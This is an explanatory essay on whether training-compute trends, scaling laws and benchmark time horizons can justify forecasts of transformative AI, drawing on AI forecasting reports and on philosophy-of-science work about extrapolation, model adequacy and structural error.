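# Can scaling trends and compute models justify extrapolation to transformative AI?

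## What is being extrapolated, and how far

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody has built it, so forecasters start with measurements of how much computation goes into training AI systems, how well those systems do on tests, and how fast both have been growing. They then extend these trends, or models based on them, to estimate when AI would be powerful enough to be transformative. This is extrapolation, the use of a trend line or model outside its calibration range (the range of conditions that its data cover). Any forecast of something new needs some extrapolation, but people disagree about how much the evidence can support.

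In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that an AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds that an AI that could replace the researchers would arrive before 2029.

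METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

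To turn a speed-up into a date, Lifland and colleagues extended several different curves. A straight-line continuation of recent progress in AI's research skill gives July or September 2027. An exponential through the speed-ups that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. Their full simulation gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the acceleration they infer from METR's report. These dates span more than a year, and much of the gap comes from the choice of what to extrapolate.

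### The milestones that stand in for transformative AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often replace this with something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Because the definition is about effects, no laboratory test can detect transformative AI, and the evidence for it would arrive only after the event. Most forecasters therefore predict when AI will reach narrower milestones, defined by what a system can do. The three that matter most here come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project before its November forecast.

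- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a practical test: the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research. Besides coding, this takes "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, at the level of the best human researcher.
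- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

None of these targets is transformative AI. An AI company could have an automated coder while the world economy grew at its old rate. The forecast date can also change a lot depending on the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two targets sound nearly the same.

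Forecasts differ even for the same milestone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each used the same modeling framework to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Their 90th percentiles, the dates by which each was 90% sure it would have arrived, ranged from April 2030 to October 2070.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Because the numbers vary so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude above GPT-3. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that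 year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

That second ingredient is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Astral Codex Ten gives a rate of 3.0-fold a year, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a result that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year takes 10²⁴ the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference year. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold (the inputs are rounded), or roughly one order of magnitude.

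Compute models, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" forecast, project this quantity forward until it reaches an assumed requirement. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Bio Anchors at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in a little under twelve years. If only training compute grew and algorithms did not improve, it would take almost twenty-two.

The evidence for training compute is firmer than the evidence for algorithmic gain, though. A developer can count the operations in a training run, but the algorithmic gain rests on an estimate of how much compute today's performance would have required with the reference year's methods. Most such runs never happened. For a modern model and a reference year of 2020, the run would have to be far larger than any carried out so far.

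The definition also helps in interpreting METR's "twice as fast". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats overall capability progress as growth in effective compute. Suppose the pace of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year, doubles while training compute grows as before. On the figures above, effective compute would have to grow about 114-fold a year (10.7 squared). Training compute would still supply a factor of only 3.6, so algorithms would have to supply a factor of about 32 a year instead of 3. In orders of magnitude, that is roughly three times the old pace of algorithmic progress, which nobody counts directly. Cotra's own estimate, on slightly different assumptions, is 2.5 to 3 times.

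### The three links in the argument

The case for extrapolating from these quantities to transformative AI has three links:

1. The inputs to AI keep growing over time.
2. More input yields higher measured performance.
3. Higher measured performance yields transformative effects.

Inputs have the longest record. Astral Codex Ten places a kink in the growth of training runs around 2010, so the data on the present trend cover about sixteen years. A forecast for 2027 extends that trend by about one more year. A forecast that needs all twelve orders of magnitude extends it much further. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the field has covered about six of the twelve, and the other six lie outside the range of the data. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth will slow soon as developers reach limits in chip production, investment, recruitment or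 energy. Past training runs are weak evidence about those limits because the runs were too small to test them.

Training experiments provide one of two kinds of evidence that greater inputs improve performance. They yield scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this error can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training. That error does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. So even if scaling laws are accurate, they cover only part of what developers now use compute for.

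To extrapolate the abilities of finished systems, forecasters rely on test results, most often the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is therefore based on tasks that take humans up to a day or so, largely in software and with checkable answers. The AI Futures team has guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. In working hours, that is perhaps 4 to 20 times the longest horizon measured so far, which is not very far at this rate of doubling.

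Little data connects measured performance to effects, and it is uncertain even whether test performance carries over to ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

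Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the extrapolated results by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the present pace. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the benchmark trend has the wrong slope for real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct it.

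Forecasters also have to decide what score counts as reaching a milestone. Writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month at 80% success or of 100 years. Those answers differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. Forecasters who agree that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months could therefore still disagree by three years about when the milestone will be reached.

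The last step in the extrapolation is from real work to the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. AI may well spread faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but no AI system has yet transformed an economy, so this last step has no calibration range.

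One way around this is to extrapolate an economic effect directly. The AI Futures Project took the revenue of frontier AI companies, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and found that at that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This extends the curve by a factor of 5,000, and the group notes that every previous fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. The group gives this method some weight, but less than it gives its own model.

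The time span of a forecast is thus a poor guide to how far it extrapolates beyond its data. The November forecast is for barely a year ahead, but it concerns an AI company running its research without human researchers, which no AI company has ever done.

### Three ways an extrapolation can go wrong

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form is assumed to be correct. For example, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

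Structural error comes from the form of the model, such as a wrong curve or a missing cause, so changing the parameter values cannot remove it. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the project changed how it modeled the automation of AI research.

A regime change is a change in the process that produced the past data, after which the fitted relation no longer holds. If Cotra is right that AI is now dramatically accelerating AI research, then trend lines from the years when humans did nearly all of that research describe a process that has ended.

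The boundary between the last two depends on the model. AI that speeds up AI research is a regime change for a bare trend line, but a model that already includes this feedback should still hold when the speed-up happens. If it doesn't, its structure or parameter values are wrong. The AI Futures model includes the feedback, but in August its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's report. They looked for the mistake in both the model's parameters and its form, and reached no strong conclusion.

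Running a model many times with different inputs produces a spread of dates, but that spread reflects only the uncertainty built into the model, so forecasters adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put his median date for an automated coder at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, largely to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages it left out.

There are four main views on whether such extrapolation is justified. Some people hold that trends are the best guide available, and the AI Futures Project guesses that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Others think that only a model of the causes can support a forecast this far ahead, because a trend line alone doesn't account for a chip shortage or an automated researcher. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to this view too, which is why it builds such models. Skeptics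 reply that neither method can support dated probabilities, and that giving numbers only hides ignorance, a criticism that Astral Codex Ten reports and rejects. Sarma and colleagues consider both methods useful within stated limits, and advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates.

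## When a model can be trusted outside the data it was fitted to

Climate scientists, toxicologists and economists argued about extrapolation long before AI forecasters did. They all use models to draw conclusions about conditions they can't observe, and philosophers of science have tried to work out when that is reasonable.

Thompson and Smith (2019) begin *Escape from model-land* with a mistake they have met in fields from weather forecasting to reindeer management, that of assuming a model's results hold in the real world. They use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a simulation is perfect. For example, someone might see an event in 300 of a model's 1,000 runs and announce that it has a 30% chance of happening. That figure applies to the real world only if the model is good enough, and running the model again cannot establish that.

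They describe two ways to judge whether a model can be trusted. The first is to keep making predictions about cases the model has not seen and count how often they come true. This works for what they call weather-like tasks. A daily weather forecaster soon learns how many days ahead the forecasts hold up, and in which seasons they do worst. Climate-like tasks allow no such record because the outcome comes too late to help with the decision. That leaves the second way, which is expert judgement of the model's assumptions and of how well it reproduces the past. In a later set of slides, *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson draws the same line between interpolation, where confidence comes from the data, and extrapolation, where it comes from judging whether the assumptions will go on being true.

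Judgement is weaker support for a forecast than a track record, but no forecaster can avoid it. Thompson and Smith point out that anyone who presents raw model output as a prediction is already judging the model's structure to be perfect, which is often demonstrably false. Eli Lifland was more open about his judgement when he gave a later date for an automated coder than his group's model did. Climate scientists are also more open about theirs when they widen their models' ranges in assessments.

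The hardest thing to allow for is what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an important event that the model cannot produce. For example, a model that doesn't include wars gives a war over chip factories a probability of zero, however many times anyone runs it. If such a war happens, the model's probabilities need replacing.

A good fit to past data is only weak evidence that a model will be adequate under conditions nobody has observed, though a bad fit can show fairly conclusively that the model is inadequate.

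### Adequacy for a purpose

Whether a model is good enough depends on what it is used for. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that it is usually a mistake to ask whether a model is true, because modelers deliberately omit and idealize things, knowing that the result is false as a full description. Evidence can support the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker also objects to the idea that a match with observations "confirms the model", because people who believe this start to trust its other results, including ones distorted by its simplifications.

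Parker calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of use if using it in that way, in circumstances of that kind, is very likely to achieve the purpose. One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model at the US National Hurricane Center, where forecasters want to know whether the sea will rise past a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate for this type of use if forecasters would nearly always get the answer right using their usual methods in a climate like today's. The same equations might no longer be adequate in a different climate or with different methods.

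Transformative AI will arrive at most once. If a model predicts the right year, it will have been adequate in that one case, possibly by luck. Planners need to know in advance whether this type of model is reliable, so their evidence has to come from other uses of it.

Parker calls evidence from a model's performance in other cases indirect. Someone who predicts the output of wind turbines can test the model directly by comparing its forecast with the next day's output. Modelers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to test a model of the radioactive plume, so they check how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. If the terrain there is simpler than the terrain around the reactor, success gives only weak support. How a model is built can matter as well. If a climate model represents the ocean as a slab with no internal motion, it can't show how the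 ocean's motion will change, even if it simulates past temperatures very well.

Under this approach, a model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent models less weight, or none, in estimating future warming, but not in estimating some other variables. Similarly, someone could reasonably trust the trend in training compute for planning next year's power supply but distrust it for predicting when research will be automated.

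In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate data when one group generates them and another uses them. Wallis's case comes from microbiome research, but the work is divided similarly in AI forecasting, where many forecasters extrapolate from measurements that METR or Epoch AI collected.

### The extrapolator's circle

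An indirect test is only useful if the test case resembles the target in the ways that matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines the problem of finding out whether it does in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. People extrapolate when they can't study the target well enough directly. But to show that the model suits the target, they seem to need detailed knowledge of the target, which would make the model unnecessary. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

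What Steel calls simple induction means carrying a result over from one system to another unless there is a specific reason not to. Trott points out that this makes an extrapolation look better justified when people know less about the two systems, because they can name fewer differences between them.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the model, stage by stage. Then they compare the model with the target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would change the result. They can skip an early stage if any difference there would have to show up at a later stage that they do check.

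His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that certain molds produce. Scientists knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had higher rates of cancer, but that alone did not prove causation, and scientists could not run a trial that fed people the poison. They needed another way to tell whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

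Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize aflatoxins. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice were extremely effective at detoxifying aflatoxins, while rats and humans were not. In rat liver cells, the surviving product bound to guanine in DNA, and those cells had unusually many mutations of a specific kind. The same mutations appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice were. Human cells also accumulated more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, so Trott suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in humans, but cautions that the comparison was between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats.

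This avoids the circularity because the researchers needed only partial knowledge of the target, which they could get because humans and human cells already existed. Forecasters of transformative AI have no sample of their target, so they can only check the stages that have already happened, for example by comparing the speed-up that a model predicts for AI research this year with the speed-up that companies measure. This comparison could reveal an error in the model's early stages, but it wouldn't test the later ones.

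### Which regularities to project

Even if there is no doubt about the target, past data don't determine how a trend will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue", in what he called the new riddle of induction. Hetzroni's *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments* defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after that time will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Both inferences have the same logical form and fit the same observations.

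Nearly everyone would predict that future emeralds will be green, and the riddle is to explain what justifies that prediction. Philosophers call a property projectible if its past instances are a good guide to future ones. Hilary Putnam took projectibility to be a matter of degree. W. V. Quine thought that people gradually refine their sense of which things are alike, and that the groupings that survive in successful theories reflect real similarities in the world. Richard Boyd put more weight on background theory. On that view, chemistry justifies projecting "green" because it explains why emeralds have their color and gives no reason for the color to depend on when someone looks.

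The same problem comes up with growth curves, in a form that isn't contrived. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. The first grows exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.72) each period, so it equals eᵗ after t periods. The second follows the logistic curve 1,000 / (1 + 999e⁻ᵗ), which starts out growing at almost exactly the same rate but levels off as it approaches 1,000.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential divided by logistic |
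|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 23 |

After three periods the curves differ by about 2%. If each measurement could be off by 10%, nobody could tell which curve the data came from. After seven periods they differ by a factor of 2, and after ten by a factor of 23. The ratio between the curves is exactly 1 + (eᵗ − 1)/1,000, so the term that separates them starts off tiny and then grows as fast as the trend.

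Ordinary error bars cover uncertainty about a model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Suppose a forecaster with three periods of data assumes exponential growth and knows the growth rate to within 5%. The forecast for period ten then runs from about 13,000 to 36,000. If the logistic curve is the right one, the true value is 957, far below that range.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the milestone. The exponential reaches a value of 500 after 6.2 periods and the logistic after 6.9, which may be close enough. The exponential reaches 2,000 after 7.6 periods, but the logistic never does, so the same three periods of data may be of no use for dating that milestone.

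More decimal places in the early data would help in this example, but real data are noisy, and the candidate curves may speed up, slow down, or level off at any height. People have fitted such competing curves to AI data too. Boyd suggests a better remedy, which is to look beyond the curve for background knowledge about what is growing. A biologist who sees bacteria multiply in a dish expects the growth to level off, because bacteria need food and the dish holds a limited amount.

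### When a slightly wrong model misleads

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a very small structural error in a nonlinear model can ruin its forecasts, including probabilistic ones.

Frigg and colleagues start from the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in a chaotic system's starting state grows until it dominates the outcome. Forecasters can handle this well by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting the spread of results as probabilities. That works if the model's equations are exactly right, so Frigg and colleagues ask what happens if they are only nearly right.

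In their example, r is the number of fish in a pond as a share of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that next week's value will be 4r(1 − r). This rule, called the logistic map, is chaotic, unlike the smooth logistic curve above. The true rule is 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2r(1 − 2r² + r³). From the same starting value, the two rules give results that never differ by more than 0.005 after one week.

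The apprentice runs the model from 1,024 starting points and sorts the results into 32 bins. After two weeks and after four, the resulting probabilities agree fairly well with those from the true rule. After eight weeks the two distributions hardly overlap, so the apprentice assigns almost no probability to what actually happens. Frigg and colleagues repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half were about as bad as in the first example.

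The apprentice opens a casino and offers odds based on the four-week forecasts, which had looked fine. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. They know no more than the apprentice does, and each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes within one band of stated probability. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with. In 2,048 versions of the casino, each with £1 million in capital, most go bust within a few rounds and the last goes bust after 40. Small errors in the probabilities are enough to bankrupt the casinos because they keep offering odds based on them.

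Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, after a moth that is better camouflaged than a butterfly. Frigg and colleagues use the idea of structural stability to argue that the effect extends beyond their pond example. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behavior only slightly. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot even be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model to make predictions should have to argue that it is stable. They admit that they know of no rigorous proof that instability makes probability forecasts go wrong in the way they do in the pond example.

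The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors think this proves much less than it seems to. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) treats the case as an argument by analogy, from the pond to models in general, and looks for places where the analogy fails. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that structural error seems in some cases to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos would, and ask how common such cases are. They argue that structural stability concerns the overall pattern of a system's behavior, not the size of an error, so a model could lack it and still give temperatures accurate enough to use. They also deny that the error in the pond model is really small, and they want people to judge each model on its own merits.

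Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how good its probability forecasts can be. According to Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, the two camps are closer than they sound, since both accept that structural error can be a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how far the worry extends.

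Winsberg's side seems right that the pond example doesn't discredit nonlinear models in general. But this offers AI forecasters little reassurance, and neither does the fact that their trends are smooth rather than chaotic. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (2022) argues that small errors in a model's dynamics can produce wrong results without anything like chaos, and that chaos-like behavior doesn't guarantee wrong results. The exponential and logistic curves illustrate the first point. They aren't chaotic, yet they go from 2% apart to 23-fold apart in seven periods. Both examples violate the assumption that a model close to the truth will give predictions close to what happens, which Frigg and colleagues call the closeness-to-goodness link.

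### Agreement among models

If one model might have the wrong structure, researchers can build several and see whether they agree. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this method, which philosophers call robustness analysis, for the study of populations in 1966. Every model of a population contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

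Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five models has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and a forecaster considers yes and no equally likely before consulting them. If the models' errors are independent and all five say yes, the chance that yes is right rises to about 99%. If the models all depend on one shared assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance is 70%, the same as if the forecaster had consulted only one.

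Wendy Parker concluded in 2011 that agreement among climate models does not by itself warrant much extra confidence in what they agree on, because modelers borrow components from one another, face the same limits on computing power and leave out the same poorly understood processes. Thompson and Smith object on more basic grounds to treating the share of models that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome. Forecasters handle uncertainty about the starting state by varying a finite list of numbers, but the possible structures of a model form no such list, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them.

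Michael Weisberg proposes a more modest role for robustness that is less vulnerable to these objections. He argues that once modelers find a result that many models share, they should look for the common structure that produces it. In a wide range of predator-prey models, for instance, a poison that kills both species raises the proportion of prey. These models share one feature: the predator population grows faster when prey are plentiful, and the prey population does worse when predators are plentiful. Robustness analysis shows that the result will tend to follow wherever this feature holds. Only observation can establish whether it holds for a real population of fish or insects.

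When a forecaster compares models, the number of models matters less than how much their assumptions differ. Ten exponential trends with different growth rates would all fail to predict a ceiling on growth. Adding a logistic model, or a model of the supply of some scarce input, would test the forecast better than adding another exponential.

### When the process changes

An extrapolation can fail because the model misdescribes the process behind the data, even if that process stays the same. It can also fail after a regime change, when the process itself changes and a relation that the model described correctly no longer holds.

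The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in 1976. Economists were predicting the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past data. Lucas objected that these equations partly reflect how people behave under the existing policy, so when a new policy changes their behavior, the fitted numbers change too. For example, lower unemployment had for years gone along with higher inflation, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. But when inflation stays high, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. The earlier relation held only while people expected low inflation.

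Steel discusses a similar case, retold by Trott, from a Malaysian village. An irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first everyone gained, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But growing two crops meant harvesting quickly, and landowners found it better to rent machines than to hire people. Wages declined, and so did the feasts and harvest bonuses that richer farmers had used to secure labor. Someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could still have predicted the effects wrongly, because the project changed the economy.

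Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability that affect forecasts. The first is ordinary chance, as in roulette. The second comes from distributions in which extreme outcomes are fairly common, so a forecaster knows they will happen but not when. In the third, the distribution itself shifts without warning. During the 2008 financial crisis, investment managers complained of one event after another that lay many standard deviations from the average. Several independent draws that extreme, all in the same direction, would be highly unlikely. Hendry argues that the average had moved, so the events were ordinary under the new distribution and seemed extreme only because the managers were still using the old average.

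A model's forecasts are about as accurate as its fit to past data if the world stays the same, but they can be much less accurate if it changes. Hendry shows that during the Great Recession, the Bank of England's COMPASS model and a simple statistical model of US output both forecast growth while output was falling sharply. These errors were systematic because most economic forecasting models have a built-in long-run equilibrium, and their forecasts keep returning to it even after the real equilibrium has shifted.

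Hendry adds that after a shift of this kind, forecasts of growth rates eventually become accurate again, but forecasts of levels don't until someone re-estimates or corrects the model. This matters for forecasting dates because a capability milestone is a level. If AI progress stalled for two years and then resumed at its old pace, a forecast of the pace would soon look right again, but the predicted date for the milestone would still be two years too early.

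Hendry found that when distributions shift, a forecasting rule with no causal content can do better than a model that captured the causes correctly in the past. A rule such as "next quarter will be like this one" adapts as soon as new data come in, whereas the causal model keeps predicting a return to its old equilibrium. This helps people who can update every quarter, but it is much less useful to someone who has to decide now from a ten-year forecast and will get no new data until it is too late.

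### Five tests for an extrapolation

These arguments suggest five things to check before relying on a model outside its calibration range.

1. A causal reason for the curve's form. Since several curves usually fit, the forecaster should be able to explain why growth takes this shape and what would end it, using knowledge that doesn't come from the curve itself.
2. Success out of sample at a comparable distance. A model that its makers fitted over three factors of ten, and that then predicted a fourth, has earned some trust for a fifth. It has earned very little for a twelfth. Distance here means how far conditions move beyond the data, whatever the number of years.
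3. A stable measure. The quantity has to mean the same thing at the far end as it did in the data. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is no guide to colder temperatures, however accurate it was above that point.
4. Stable causes. The forecaster should list what drove the past trend and ask whether each driver will continue, including whether the trend itself, or people's response to forecasts of it, will change them.
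5. Robustness across models that differ in structure. Agreement counts to the extent that the models make different assumptions about the step most in doubt.

The second test comes closest to direct evidence, and for a milestone just beyond the data it can outweigh gaps in the others. Hendry's results suggest this for short-range forecasts that people update often. As the distance grows, comparable successes run out, and the forecast depends more on the causal explanation and on the judgement that the causes will last. A forecaster who has neither can still extend the line, but only simple induction supports the more distant predictions.

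## Training experiments: what scaling laws predict and where they stop

Researchers can test scaling laws more directly than any other evidence in this field. A developer can predict how well a large model will do at its training task, then train the model and compare. Recent predictions of this kind have been within 1% of the measured result for models trained with a hundred or more times the compute of the runs used to make the predictions. It is much harder to predict what abilities a model with a given score on its training task will have.

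### How the experiment works

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, since e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides a scaling-law study into four stages. Researchers first choose a recipe, which covers the design of the models, the data and the training settings at each size. They then train a series of models with that recipe and measure each one's loss, usually on text kept out of the training data. Next, they fit a curve to the results. Finally, they test the curve by training a larger model with the same recipe.

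The most widely used curve is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

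Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated these numbers from 240 training runs:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, a model the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those figures into the formula gives a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752, so the predicted loss is 1.974. About 92% of that loss is the floor E, which scaling cannot reduce.

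### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, made scaling laws famous in 2020 when they found that loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and compute. They also used their curves to advise developers to train very large models on relatively little data for a given compute budget. This advice was mistaken, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of many training runs instead of from finished runs.

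In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla. It used as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two.

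Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's correction also contained an error, because the software used to fit its formula had stopped too early. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

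For Chinchilla itself, Hoffmann's coefficients give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97, a gap of under 3%. The gap matters more at larger scales. With about 54 times Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's coefficients predict a loss below 1.817, which no model could reach under the corrected ones. Both versions use the same formula and describe the same experiments, so they differ only in their parameter values.

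### The record of advance predictions

OpenAI made the best-known scaling-law prediction while training GPT-4. It fitted L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the final loss and C is training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used this fit shortly after the run began to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, without any partial results from the run, and the prediction was highly accurate.

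In a more recent test, the open research group Marin registered a forecast before training the largest model in its Delphi series, a run of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to the page for a smaller model in the series, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that the method also worked outside language, where a law for models of particle-physics data predicted five new runs with a maximum error of 0.66%, at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit.

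This record is good support for extrapolating two to four orders of magnitude when the training recipe stays the same, but much weaker support for a compute model that has to extrapolate twelve.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

To forecast a date, one usually has to work backwards from a target loss to the compute needed to reach it. This is far less precise than predicting the loss of a given run, because the loss curve flattens as it approaches its floor. By Besiroglu's formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% takes about 2.1 times as much compute if model size and data grow together. For a model with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the next 1% takes about 190 times as much. A 1% error in the target loss therefore causes a much larger error in the compute estimate near the floor.

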